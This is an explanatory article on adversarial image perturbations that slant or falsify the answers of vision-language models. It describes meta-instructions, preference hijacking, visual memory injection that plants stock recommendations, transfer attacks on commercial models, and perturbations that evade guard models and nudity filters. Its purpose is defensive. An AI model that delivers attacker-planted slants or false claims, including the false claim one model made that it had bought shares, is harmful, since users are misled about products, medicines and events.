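# Detecting and defending against images that bias the answers of vision-language models

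## How an altered image biases a model's answer

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text as input and answers in text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, interpret charts, compare products and check whether a news picture is genuine. An attacker can bias the answers by making small changes to an image that are hard for a person to see. The answer still reads as normal, but it carries an opinion, a promotion or a falsehood that the attacker chose. Researchers call such an image an adversarial example, a general term for any input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model go wrong.

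In *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made several copies of a chart of a stock's performance, each with a different faint pattern of changed pixels, and asked LLaVA, an open-source VLM, about them. Every answer drew on the chart, but one treated the stock's performance as good news, another treated it as bad news, and others added spam or a web address that the attacker had picked. A user who asks whether the price history is a reason to buy gets an answer that is about the right chart but biased in the direction the attacker chose.

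### From pixels to words

A VLM of the common design has three parts. The image encoder cuts the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a vector, which is a list of numbers. A small connecting network converts those vectors to the format that the third part, a language model, uses for words. The user's question goes through a similar conversion: the software splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each. The vectors that represent an image or a text inside the model are its embedding. The VLM joins the two sets of vectors, and the language model writes its answer from the joined sequence, one token at a time. Zhang and colleagues write the process as

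$$\theta(p,x)=\theta_{dec}\left(\theta^{T}_{enc}(p)\oplus\theta^{I}_{enc}(x)\right)=y$$

where $p$ is the user's question, $x$ the image, $\theta^{T}_{enc}$ and $\theta^{I}_{enc}$ the text and image encoders, $\oplus$ the joining of their outputs, $\theta_{dec}$ the language model and $y$ the answer.

The attack depends on the step that joins image features to the language model. In LLaVA-1.5, the connecting layer maps image features directly into the language model's word-embedding space, according to *Counting Circuits* (2026). *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes how image-patch vectors in Qwen2.5-VL, a later open model, enter the language model's context exactly as the embedding of any other token would. Newer models keep this design. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same three parts, plus a mechanism that also feeds image vectors into deeper layers of the language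 model. Qwen3.5 still inserts its visual tokens into the stream of language tokens, according to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026).

Each new word of the answer depends on the whole sequence of vectors, so a vector from a patch of sky can shift the choice of words much as a vector from a typed instruction can. In 2021, Lester and colleagues steered a language model by adjusting its input vectors directly, without looking for words that would produce them, and called the adjusted vectors a soft prompt. An attacker normally cannot use a soft prompt, since chat windows accept words and not vectors. An image gives the attacker similar control, because pixel values come in such fine steps that changing them can adjust the resulting vectors almost continuously. Changing the text gives less control, since a word either becomes another word or stays as it is, and odd wording is easy to spot.

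A perturbation (the change an attacker makes to an image's pixels) can act like a written prompt even when the image's embedding, its representation inside the model, doesn't resemble the prompt's. In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) informally tried to push an image's embedding close to that of a written instruction. They could not get close enough to affect the model's behaviour, and an earlier group had failed in the same way. Image and text embeddings lie in separate regions, a separation called the modality gap. The team succeeded by instead searching for an image that made the model's word probabilities match those it would produce with the instruction typed in.

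Some perturbations have effects that typed instructions lack. LLaVA almost never answered in Spanish when asked to in writing, but Zhang and colleagues got it to do so a fair part of the time with a perturbed image. Their untested conjecture is that training the underlying language model to be a VLM suppressed some of its abilities, and that the right vectors recover them. The perturbation contains no hidden writing. They also tried the older method of writing an instruction in nearly invisible letters, but it failed on their three target models, which could not read even plain black text on white.

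### Finding the perturbation

If $x$ is the original image and $\delta$ the perturbation, the model receives $x+\delta$. To keep $\delta$ hard to see, the attacker works under a perturbation budget, the largest change allowed. The usual way to state it is

$$\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

which means that no single colour value may move by more than $\epsilon$. A standard digital image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets a value of 120 end up anywhere between 112 and 128. That sounds like very little room. But an image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values, and the attacker can set every one of them separately.

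Another way to measure the change is the $L_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A limit on this norm caps the total change but lets a few pixels change more than the rest. In their survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) treat all such limits as stand-ins for what a person would fail to notice, though they are rough ones. For their main experiments, on 15 pictures from two standard photo collections, Zhang and colleagues used a limit of 32/255, four times the more common 8/255, and a change of that size may well show on a flat background. Smaller limits steered the model's answers less. Even at 4/255 or 8/255, some attacks leave faint features that an attentive person can find in a high-resolution picture, as Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) acknowledge about their own images in *Laundering AI Authority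 with Adversarial Examples*. Visibility is therefore a matter of degree, and a claim about an attack is hard to interpret without knowing the limit used.

Most attackers find $\delta$ by projected gradient descent. The method starts from the clean image and a set of answers the attacker wants. It runs the model and computes a loss, which is high when the model gives those answers a low probability. It then computes the gradient of that loss, which shows whether slightly increasing each colour value in the image would make the answers more or less likely. The method moves each value a small step in the direction that makes them more likely, brings any value that has exceeded the budget back within it, and repeats the process. The model's weights stay fixed throughout.

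For slanted answers the difficulty lies in choosing what to aim for, because the attacker does not know what the user will ask. Zhang and colleagues had ChatGPT write 100 questions about each image and then answer them with the intended slant, for instance with a positive spin. They used 40 of these pairs for the search and kept the other 60 for testing. The search looks for one perturbation that works across the questions $p_i$ and their slanted answers $y_i^{(z)}$:

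$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \sum_i \mathcal{L}\left(\theta(p_i,\,x+\delta),\,y_i^{(z)}\right)$$

Here $z$ stands for the attacker's aim and $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss. Since every question in the training set has its own answer, the search must find a perturbation that biases answers in general, because forcing one stock sentence would not work. The search ran for 2,000 steps of 1/255 each and took between one and three and a half hours per image on one or two graphics processors. The researchers call the result a meta-instruction, meaning a hidden instruction, carried by a perturbation, that sets the manner or viewpoint of answers but not their exact words.

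An attacker needs the model's weights to compute gradients. This is called white-box access, and anyone has it when the developer publishes the weights. An attacker with black-box access can at most send inputs and look at outputs. According to Jain and colleagues, this attacker can either estimate from many queries how to change the image, or make the image against another model to which they have white-box access and hope that it also works on the target. When an image made against one model also works on another, this is called transfer. Some attackers have access that falls between the two. For example, a company may fine-tune a public model and keep its own version private, but an attacker can still make images against the public original, which is closely related to the target.

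### Slanted answers and plausible false answers

The answers that result are of two kinds, and a defence that handles one may do nothing about the other.

A slanted answer describes the image correctly but carries a sentiment, opinion or promotion that the attacker chose. The stock chart is one example. In another from the same paper, LLaVA assessed a diagram of a research method favourably or unfavourably depending on the perturbation. The researchers tested this because they had received conference reviews written by a language model.

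An altered image can lead a model to give a plausible false answer, which is wrong about what the image shows but reads as ordinary. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues perturbed a picture of Roaccutane, an acne medicine that can cause severe birth defects, towards a picture of Natalben, a supplement for pregnant women. They then asked models whether the pictured product was safe to take while pregnant. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.4, said it was generally safe, as did most of the other commercial models they tried. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), a VLM describes a military tank as an ambulance.

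The search behind these false answers is simpler than the one for slant. It needs no questions and no wanted sentences. The attacker picks a target picture and adjusts the source image until its embedding lies close to the target's:

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \sum_{f}\ \mathrm{Sim}\left(f(x'),f(x_{target})\right)$$

Each $f$ is a public image encoder, and Sim measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. The objective doesn't involve the language model. When a VLM processes the altered image, its language model receives something close to the embedding of a supplement box and gives an answer that would be correct for one, so the error comes entirely from the encoder's output. Researchers have found that such images transfer between models more reliably than images that carry instructions, and Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues attribute this to low-level visual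 representations that many encoders share.

A model's output can be both correct and biased only when the task has several acceptable outputs. *Spinning Language Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2021) made this point about text. For example, an accurate summary can be warm or cold in tone, but a label that is either right or wrong can't be slanted and still be correct. The same reasoning applies to images. An attacker can bias the answer to "Does this chart call for buying the stock?" without making it false, because many answers are defensible. "What was the closing price on the last day?" has only one correct answer, so an attacker can change it only by making it false.

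Zhang and colleagues state the goal of the slant attack with two predicates, functions that return 1 for yes and 0 for no. The first, $\alpha(y,z)$, equals 1 when the answer $y$ meets the attacker's aim $z$, such as "positive" or "contains this web address". The second, $\beta(p,x,y)$, equals 1 when $y$ is an appropriate response to question $p$ about image $x$. The attacker wants both to hold for the altered image $x_\delta = x+\delta$:

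$$\alpha\left(\theta(p,x_\delta),z\right)=\beta\left(p,x_\delta,\theta(p,x_\delta)\right)=1$$

and wants $x_\delta$ to stay close enough to $x$ that a person takes it for the original. Drop $\alpha$ and there is no attack. Drop $\beta$ and the user notices. *Attention Hijacking* (2026), for example, describes images that draw the same fixed response whatever the user asks. Such an image can satisfy $\alpha$ perfectly, but someone who puts two unrelated questions and gets one sentence twice will suspect something. A plausible false answer fits the scheme in a different way: it fails $\beta$ for the picture the user is looking at and satisfies it for the target picture that the user never sees.

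Evaluating the predicates takes judgement, and the experiments settle $\beta$ less firmly than $\alpha$. The researchers checked $\alpha$ with automatic classifiers, a search for the exact web address, and ChatGPT's assessment of political bias. For $\beta$, they used ChatGPT to judge whether each answer was relevant to the image's label and addressed the question. About 96% of answers passed. This shows that the answers stayed on topic, but not that every detail was right, since an answer can be relevant to a chart and still misread it. The perturbations also moved the images' embeddings further from the originals than ordinary edits such as blurring or flipping did, which the researchers take as a sign that some of the content was lost. A real attack may well produce answers that are mainly slanted but also slightly false.

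### The user as victim

In the attacks considered here, the user is the victim. The attacker perturbs a legitimate image and puts it on a web page, in a social media post or in a message. A user finds it and asks a VLM about it, either directly or through an application that adds its own prompt. The attacker controls only the image and cannot add text to the conversation. They know that the user's question will probably concern the picture, but not how the user will phrase it. *DE-FIVE* (2026) gives an example in which a job applicant submits a résumé as an altered image, and a human resources manager asks a VLM-based assistant for a neutral summary.

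An attacker has time to make dozens of altered images, try each on a copy of the model or through a paid account, and release only those that work. Schlarmann and Hein (2026) stress this advantage in *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations*, and they also show how long an image can stay active. A chat system usually keeps an uploaded picture in the model's context for the rest of the conversation. They perturbed photographs of landmarks, within 8/255, and searched for changes that produced both a normal first answer and a planted recommendation later, which amounts to asking for $\beta$ early in the conversation and $\alpha$ near the end. The model named the place correctly and answered unrelated questions as usual. When the user eventually asked which stock to buy, it recommended GameStop, in some cases after more than 25 turns, when the user had little reason to connect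 the advice with the photo.

On X, anyone can post a picture and ask the Grok chatbot about it in the same thread, so an attacker can write the question as well as supply the image. The victims are the people who read the exchange. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues treat this as a separate and stronger setting. An attacker who doesn't control the question cannot produce some falsehoods. For example, no altered picture will make a model with access to current news say that a living celebrity has died, because no honest description of any picture amounts to that claim.

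In a jailbreak, unlike a slant attack, the user is usually the attacker and wants to get past the model's safety training to obtain text that the developer meant to block. Such a user does not care whether the text relates to the image. When Zhang and colleagues ran a published jailbreak method at the same budget as their own, ChatGPT judged none of the resulting answers relevant to the image. A slant attack also differs from prompt injection that takes over an automated assistant. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) counts an attack as successful when the assistant carries out a separate task set by the attacker rather than only doing what the user asked. In a slant attack, the model does the user's task, and the harm comes from how it does it.

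An attacker's slant differs from a bias that the model learned in training. A model may have learned social bias, such as describing some groups of people less favourably than others. It may also rely on what is usually true: in *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), five leading models averaged 17% accuracy on pictures of familiar things with a detail changed. Such biases affect every user and need no tampering. A perturbation affects one image, in a direction that somebody chose, and its effect disappears when the user substitutes the clean original. *Visual Persuasion* (2026) reports that ordinary, visible changes in presentation also shift what VLMs choose, so a seller can gain an edge with a better photograph and no hidden perturbation. An attacker's slant and a learned bias can look identical in a single answer, so one slanted answer is weak evidence that anyone has altered the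 image.

### Where the attacks came from

Adversarial examples are more than a decade old. The early ones made image classifiers give wrong labels, as in the textbook case of a panda labelled a gibbon. The idea of slanting a model's answers came from work on text, and at first the attacker had to control the model's training. In 2022 Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov presented summarisation models trained to give accurate summaries of any article, but positive ones whenever the article mentioned a chosen name. They called this model spinning. In 2023 they and two colleagues made images that forced a VLM to output a fixed instruction and then follow it, but the instruction was visible in the first reply. The same year, Bailey and colleagues widened the range of attacks with image hijacks, one of which made LLaVA answer as though the Eiffel Tower had moved to Rome. Zhang and colleagues, a group that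 again included Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, introduced meta-instructions in 2024 and published the work at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025. Meta-instructions put the spin in the image, so the attacker no longer has to alter the model. In 2026 attackers used a transfer technique from 2016 to obtain the false answers about Roaccutane from commercial models whose weights they never had.

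## Which attacks a defender has to plan for

Published success rates for these attacks range from no measurable effect to 100%. Much of the variation depends on what the attacker wants the answer to say and whether the attacker has the model's weights. Most of the evidence on slanted answers comes from direct attacks on open models, while the evidence on plausible false answers includes attacks on commercial models whose weights the researchers never had.

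### Slanted answers from open models

Zhang and colleagues tested the widest range of slants. With full access to the weights, they made meta-instructions for twelve aims against three open-source VLMs (MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and InstructBLIP). The results come from the 15 images described earlier, with questions that the search had not used. A model will describe some pictures warmly even when they are unaltered, so an attack counts only if it beats the rate on the clean image. Each cell below gives the share of answers that met the aim, first for the clean image and then for the altered one.

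| Aim | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican slant | 0% → 45% | 0% → 18% | 0% → 27% |
| Democratic slant | 0% → 38% | 0% → 15% | 0% → 37% |
| Positive sentiment | 18% → 44% | 13% → 41% | 11% → 43% |
| Negative sentiment | 16% → 33% | 3% → 5% | 26% → 18% |
| Promotion of an investment | 0% → 51% | 0% → 33% | 0% → 49% |
| Attacker's web address | 0% → 22% | 0% → 25% | 0% → 31% |

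The attack was least effective at making answers negative. It had almost no effect on LLaVA, and on InstructBLIP the altered images produced fewer negative answers than the clean ones. Even when the researchers asked for negative answers in the text prompt, InstructBLIP gave them only 2% of the time, so the failure there may be due more to the model than to the attack.

In nearly every cell, most answers about an altered image did not meet the attacker's aim. That success rate is still enough for an attacker who posts one image to thousands of people. A defender who checks a suspicious image with a single question will often get a normal-looking answer and miss the attack.

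A model that ignores a typed instruction may still follow it when an altered image carries it. InstructBLIP promoted the investment in 1% of answers when the prompt told it to, and in 49% when the image perturbation carried the instruction. If a team types "answer with a Republican slant" and sees little effect, it still knows very little about how vulnerable its model is to altered images.

These figures depend on the 32/255 budget. At 16/255, the share of positive answers from MiniGPT-4 fell from 44% to 26%. The researchers give the clean rate as 18% in two places and 8% in another, so the remaining effect is either 8 or 18 percentage points. When they capped the total change to the image instead of the change to each colour value, the share reached 83% at the loosest cap they tried.

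They also tested images made against one version of MiniGPT-4 on other models. On four other open models, positive answers rose by 17 to 34 percentage points compared with clean images. On GPT-4o, OpenAI's commercial model at the time, positive answers fell from 28% to 23% and negative answers rose from 5% to 6%. Neutral answers rose from 67% to 83%, but a model might also give more neutral answers because it interprets perturbed images less accurately.

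These figures probably overstate how well the attack transfers. The researchers saved ten versions of each perturbation and reported whichever worked best on the target, which an attacker can do only by testing on the target too. The effect of this selection is visible in the results. InstructBLIP gave negative answers 42% of the time to images made against MiniGPT-4, but 18% of the time to images made against InstructBLIP itself. The transfer test also covered only sentiment, so it doesn't show whether attacks that add political slant or promotion would work on GPT-4o.

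### A stronger method, and perturbations that fit many pictures

*Phi* (Preference Hijacking; Lan, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives good reason to doubt that LLaVA's 5% means some models are hard to turn negative. For every question, the attack uses one answer with the opinion the attacker wants and one with the opposite opinion, and searches for a perturbation that makes the first more likely and the second less likely. The attacker can get both answers from people or from another model that has no safety training, so the target model's tendency to avoid rude answers doesn't limit which answers the search can aim for.

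The team picked a photograph of a city, one of a pizza and one of a person, and tried to make models critical of each. To measure the effect, they used a multiple-choice test in which the model chose between a critical answer and a favourable one. They also had GPT-4o score free answers from 1 to 5 for how fully each expressed the intended opinion.

On LLaVA-1.5, the share of critical choices rose from 18.5% to 74.1% for the city, from 11.8% to 50% for the pizza and from 0% to 60% for the person. The average score for free answers rose from between 1 and 1.5 to about 4 in all three cases. On Qwen2.5-VL, a newer model from a different family, the share of critical choices in the multiple-choice test rose more in all three cases, from 3.7% to 66.7% for the city, from 11.8% to 79.4% for the pizza and from 10% to 100% for the person.

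The team also joined each pair of contrasting pictures into one image and asked the model which picture it preferred. LLaVA-1.5 chose a war scene over a peaceful one 27.3% of the time when the image was clean and 67.3% of the time when it was altered.

These numbers rest on much less data than the earlier study's. Each test used one picture, with only 34 test questions for the pizza and 30 for the person. The two teams also attacked different versions of LLaVA, so the jump from 5% to 74% doesn't measure how much better the newer method is. Still, it shows that one failed attempt to produce negative slant is weak evidence that a model can resist it.

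These answers may also not pass as normal. The scoring rewards opinion and detail, and a high score does not show that the description is accurate. In one published example, the model describes the city with an obscenity. In another, it reports "meaty stew" on a pizza that it had described as topped with vegetables and cheese when shown the clean picture. An attentive user would notice either. The examples also support the suspicion that strongly slanted answers tend to contain some falsehoods.

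The budget also made a large difference here. For the city picture on LLaVA-1.5, the average score rose from 1.06 on the clean image to 2.22 at 8/255 and 4.00 at 16/255. A defence that works against slant at 8/255 may therefore have been tested only against a weak version of the attack.

Each perturbation described so far was made for one picture. Lan and colleagues also made borders and patches that an attacker can add to any picture of a given kind, and tested them on 60 landscapes, 50 dishes and 50 people that the search had not used. On Llama 3.2, the border raised the share of critical choices from 23% to 100% for landscapes, from 12% to 100% for food and from 22% to 72% for people. The effect on LLaVA-1.5 was smaller but consistent, with all three shares ending between 53% and 58%. The team calls these perturbations transferable because they carry over from one picture to another, but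 it made and tested each one on the same model.

A person can see these additions, though a user may well take a thin border for decoration. On LLaVA the patch took up a quarter of the picture, and the border was 42 pixels wide on each side of a 336-pixel image. Smaller ones also worked. A 14-pixel border still scored 3.45, and the score dropped to 2.55 only when the border became narrower than the small squares into which the encoder cuts the image. A patch broken into 36 such squares and scattered over the picture scored 3.62. The attacker replaces some pixels outright and leaves the rest alone, so no perturbation budget applies. Defenders therefore have to retest any defence built for faint changes spread over the whole image.

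An image can also influence answers to questions unrelated to it. Lan and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5 questions such as whether it would find being wealthy rewarding. The share of wealth-seeking choices rose from 46% to 89% when the conversation included an altered image.

### A recommendation that waits for its topic

Visual Memory Injection deliberately uses that influence. The model answers normally until the user brings up a topic the attacker chose. Schlarmann and Hein planted recommendations for GameStop shares, a Motorola phone, a political party and an "Apple iCar", which does not exist. They attacked three open models (Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5) with 20 photographs for each recommendation.

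An attack counted as successful only if the planted recommendation appeared when the topic came up and had not appeared in any earlier answer. Some images passed this test for every model and every recommendation, including the one for an imaginary car. The answers often included reasons that were not part of the planted recommendation. For example, LLaVA-OneVision generated a claim that it had bought some GameStop shares earlier that day.

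An attack that aims only at the planted sentence fails almost completely after the first exchange. Schlarmann and Hein made their images work later in the conversation by also requiring a normal first answer and varying the conversation length while searching for the images. The search used at most eight exchanges, but the images still worked after more than 25 exchanges and over 10,000 tokens of unrelated text. Rewording the trigger question reduced their success only slightly, so a filter for particular phrasings of "which stock should I buy?" would not help much.

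The planted answer in this attack is hard to classify as slanted or false, because it isn't about the picture. It is closest to a slanted answer, since the model describes the photograph correctly but a promotion the attacker chose also appears in the conversation. The usual check, asking about what the image shows, won't detect the attack.

A few of the published conversations contain possible signs of the attack. When asked how to organise an email inbox, Qwen2.5-VL began by explaining that the picture could not help with that. When asked for holiday ideas in Europe, it suggested Seville, where the landmark in the photo is located. The perturbation may have caused this, or the model may tend to refer back to photos. Such answers seem to be uncommon. Four people judged a sample of the unrelated answers from successful attacks and rated 95.2% of them helpful and appropriate.

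The attacker needs the weights of the target or of a closely related model. Images made against Qwen3-VL worked about as well on two models that other groups had fine-tuned from it, one for South-East Asian languages and one for medicine. A company with a private fine-tuned model should therefore plan as though the attacker had its weights. Schlarmann and Hein did not show the attack working on models available only through an API, and describe that as an open challenge.

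### False answers from commercial models

Attacks that change what the model perceives transfer to more models. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues made their images using only CLIP models, which are public encoders that place images and text in a shared embedding space. They then tested the images on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Alibaba and Meta.

One experiment used eight photographs of well-documented events, including the Apollo 11 moon landing, the September 11 attacks and the assassination of John F. Kennedy. Each photograph was perturbed towards the embedding of the words "fake news", and each model was asked five times whether the event was real. Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview called the events fake in 100% of runs, Grok 4.2 in 97.5%, GPT-5.4 and Llama 4 Maverick both in 67.5%, Qwen 3.6 Plus in 47.5% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 37.5%. For seven of the eight photographs, every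 model, including Claude, called the event fake at least once in five runs.

These rates are hard to interpret because they come without matching rates for the clean photographs, or for photographs perturbed by the same amount towards something unrelated. The second comparison matters because the models can notice the tampering itself. In a separate test with a pair of portraits, they correctly pointed out the perturbed one when asked, because of its visible noise. Some of the "fake" verdicts may therefore be reactions to the noise, and not to the meaning that the attackers put there. Either cause would mislead a user who reads that the moon landing was staged, but a defence might stop only one of them.

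The test on faces is easier to interpret. The team took photographs of ten public figures, perturbed each one towards each of the other nine, and asked four models to name the person in the resulting 90 images. The models named the person the attacker had chosen in 22.2% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 54.4% (Grok 4.2) of cases, and failed to name the real person in 84.4% to 95.6%. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were left out because they refuse to identify people in photographs. It is evidently much easier to prevent a correct identification than to make a model name a particular wrong person. If any wrong answer would do harm, the higher range is the one to plan for.

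The product tests matter most for anyone who runs a shopping assistant. At first, all the models preferred a $440 Casio watch to a $50 one. After the team perturbed the picture of the $50 watch towards a Rolex, all of them recommended the $50 watch. The same method can be used against a competitor's product. When the team perturbed a picture of an Apple Watch towards a toy watch made of candy, most models switched their recommendation to a Samsung. The team also replaced one picture on a page of Amazon search results with an altered picture of a candy watch. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser with a built-in assistant, viewed the page and recommended the candy watch as "more premium". These are individual demonstrations with hand-picked products, so they show that the reversal is possible but not how often it would happen across a catalogue.

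They also make the two kinds of answer harder to tell apart. The user sees an opinion about which watch is better, which is what a slant attack tries to control. The model reached that opinion because it perceived the wrong watch, but a short answer about style and build contains no false statement for the user to catch.

### Where the false answers fail

Prominent text in an image makes the attack harder, probably because current VLMs read text well. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues tried to make models name Elon Musk as the subject of news articles about other people. The attack failed on every model when they perturbed only the photograph in a screenshot of the article. It worked on several models when they perturbed the whole screenshot, including the text, but failed again when the question pointed the model to the article's text. The medicine box described earlier, which is also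 covered in lettering, needed a perturbation budget of 32/255, and even then Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the product and gave a warning.

Long answers can expose the attack. The team perturbed an image of a box of Tylenol, a common painkiller, towards the acne drug Roaccutane, and Grok 4.2 warned that it would harm the baby. The answer also explained the dangers of Roaccutane by name, so a user holding a box of Tylenol could notice the mismatch. When the prompt asked for a single sentence, Grok still gave the false warning but no longer named Roaccutane. An application that requires short answers may therefore remove the only sign of the attack that a user could notice.

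Having to keep changes to the image faint also limits the attacker. The face attack used a perturbation budget of 8/255, and at 4/255 the models almost never named the chosen person. But the attack on the Apple Watch worked at 4/255, so a low budget doesn't prevent all false answers.

Letting the model search the web may not protect it from these attacks. Google's reverse image search returned results about Elon Musk for a photograph of Donald Trump that had been perturbed to be identified as Musk. A model that uses such a search to check its initial answer could therefore confirm its mistake.

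The companies behind these commercial models have since released successors, so the exact rates describe systems that many users no longer use. The method used nothing specific to the models it fooled, and Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues predict that it will work on any model that represents images similarly enough to CLIP. Schlarmann and Hein made a small comparison between model generations using their own attack. Qwen3-VL was generally harder to manipulate than Qwen2.5-VL, but all four planted recommendations still worked on it with some images. The older rates are best treated as a reason to test the current model with newly made attack images.

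### Does slant reach commercial models?

The studies suggest that attackers can slant the answers of models whose weights they have, and can also make commercial models misperceive an image. The evidence for misperception is much stronger. In addition to the results above, Ding, Xia and colleagues, whose own attack is described next, report that earlier methods had success rates above 90% at making a commercial model describe the wrong picture.

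The evidence that attacks meant to slant answers work only on open models is weak. It consists mainly of one failed test on GPT-4o, which covered only sentiment. Lan and colleagues worked only with open models. The GPT-4o test also isn't directly comparable to the attacks on perception, because its images came from a search against a single model, while the misperceived images came from a search against several encoders at once. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may process images in some unknown way before reading them, or may use a different kind of encoder, but neither would necessarily stop a better attack.

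In *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models*, Ding, Xia and colleagues (2026) lay very faint writing over an image, then add a perturbation that moves the image's embedding towards both the attacker's sentence and a picture of that sentence. They tested commercial models including GPT-4o and GPT-5, and report that this attack makes models produce the attacker's sentence far more often than earlier methods do.

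Ding and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the answer contains, implies or acts on the attacker's sentence whatever the user asks, but the rest of the answer doesn't have to fit the question. An image that adds an endorsement to the end of an otherwise ordinary answer would be a slant attack in the sense used here, but one that draws the same out-of-place sentence every time is not. The work by Ding and colleagues therefore makes it unsafe to assume that a closed model protects its users from wording chosen by an attacker.

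Anyone who deploys an open model, or a private version of one, should plan for every attack in the table. Those who rely on a commercial model should plan for false perception now, but researchers have barely tested subtle slant on these models.

| Attack | Kind of answer | Access needed | Transfer shown | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-instructions (Zhang and colleagues) | Slanted | Weights of the target or of another open model | To other open models; positive and negative sentiment did not carry over to GPT-4o | Any question about the image |
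| Phi, single picture (Lan and colleagues) | Slanted; also opinions unrelated to the image | Weights of the target | Made and tested on the same model | Questions on the chosen subject |
| Phi, border or patch (Lan and colleagues) | Slanted | Weights of the target | To new pictures, on the same model | Questions about the picture |
| Visual Memory Injection (Schlarmann and Hein) | Normal answers, then a planted recommendation | Weights of the target or of the public model behind it | To fine-tuned versions of the same model | A chosen topic, even after 25 exchanges |
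| False perception (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues) | Plausible false answers, including reversed product recommendations | Public encoders only | To commercial models from several companies | Any question that depends on the misperceived content |
| Covert prompt injection (Ding and colleagues) | A sentence chosen by the attacker | Public encoders only | To commercial models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5 | Any question, by design |

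## Why biased answers pass checks that catch harmful ones

Most checks around deployed VLMs are designed to catch harmful text, such as instructions for making a weapon, but a biased answer usually contains no such text. Kadvil, Fares and Tal (2026) point out in *VALD* that defences designed for safety alignment, which aims to keep a model from producing harmful output, do not address attacks that steer a model towards answers that look harmless but are incorrect.

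### Filters that look for listed harms

A guard model is a separate model that reads a conversation and decides whether it is safe. NVIDIA's *nemotron-3.5-content-safety* describes a current one. This guard takes the user's prompt, and optionally an image and the answer, and labels the prompt and the answer as safe or unsafe. On request, it also lists the categories of harm it found. The problems such a guard can catch depend heavily on which categories it checks for.

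*The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) reproduces the list of categories for Llama Guard 3 Vision, an earlier guard from Meta. The list includes violent crimes, sexual content, hate, privacy, indiscriminate weapons and self-harm. A warm description of a stock chart fits none of these. The closest category, "Specialized Advice", covers financial, medical and legal advice regardless of what it recommends, so a guard that enforced it strictly would flag an answer that warned against the stock as well as one that recommended it.

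The list also includes defamation, defined as verifiably false information that injures someone's reputation. That would cover the answer in which Grok named Elon Musk as the subject of an article about an arrest. But the guard can apply the category only if it detects that the answer is false, which requires correctly identifying whom the article is about.

Some lists are broader and cover some biased answers. NVIDIA's *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* has more than 20 categories, including "Manipulation", "Fraud/Deception" and "Political/Misinformation/Conspiracy", and the newer image guard uses the same ones. An answer that calls the moon landing a fake belongs under conspiracy. An answer that calls a rising share price encouraging is harder to place, because a model could write the same sentence about the unaltered chart. The answer is manipulation if somebody altered the image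 to produce it, but its text doesn't show whether that happened.

For this guard, NVIDIA reports accuracy on several safety benchmarks but gives no separate result for slanted or mistaken answers. It also reports that the guard wrongly flags ordinary questions about images at rates ranging from 0.1% on a set of diagrams to 5.8% on a set of scanned documents. Making the guard more sensitive to try to catch slanted answers would probably raise those rates.

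A guard can have suitable categories and still learn little about slant. In *SafeAtlas-VL*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a guard with 15 categories, including "influence operations" and "false beliefs". On content that was not clearly safe, it chose the right category 76.7% of the time overall, but only 65% of the time for influence operations and 53% for false beliefs. These figures don't measure how often the guard would detect a slanted answer.

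The new guard's training data suggests that it would often miss a biased answer. The team collected pictures by matching them to descriptions such as "polarizing propaganda posters", which a stock chart does not resemble. Three existing guards labeled the answers for safety, and an answer that all three rated safe received the safest label. If those guards miss slanted answers, the new guard learns to label them safe too.

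*ProGuard* (2025) describes a guard that can create a new category when none on its list fits. It does so only after classifying the content as unsafe, so it never creates one for an answer that looks safe.

Rules written for a particular application offer more protection. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety* (2026) describes the image guard as able to enforce a customer's own policy. A shop could forbid investment tips and outside web addresses in answers about its product photos. That might well stop the promotional attacks of Zhang and colleagues, who trained their images on answers that ended with a link or a sentence recommending Bitconnect, a cryptocurrency scheme. A rule about tone is much less practical, because banning favourable answers would also block honest ones.

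The perturbation may also cause filters that inspect the image to misclassify it. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues took ten explicit photographs that two commercial nudity detectors had flagged with average confidence above 98%. They perturbed the photographs towards pictures of dolls and teddy bears, producing 100 altered images. Although both detectors had a category for this content, neither flagged any of the altered images, and both classified them as neutral with average confidence above 90%. A guard that receives the altered image along with the answer may make the same mistake as the VLM it checks.

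### Safety training and honest mistakes

Safety training teaches a model to refuse certain requests and avoid certain content. It does not help when the model misperceives an image and answers accurately based on what it perceived. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues design their attacks to exploit this gap. They imagine an attacker who can show one picture to the user and another to the model, and they look for a second picture that would lead a truthful, well-behaved model to give the answer the attacker wants. The perturbation to the user's picture then only has to make the model respond roughly as it would to the second picture.

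In one of their examples, a user on X recommends foraging for mushrooms and attaches a photograph of a death cap, which causes most fatal mushroom poisonings. The photograph has been perturbed to make the model perceive an edible oyster mushroom. When another user asks Grok to confirm the recommendation, it does. The answer would have been correct for oyster mushrooms, so training the model not to give dangerous advice would make no difference. In the Tylenol example described earlier, caution itself does the damage, because the model gives a false warning that would have been right for the drug it perceived.

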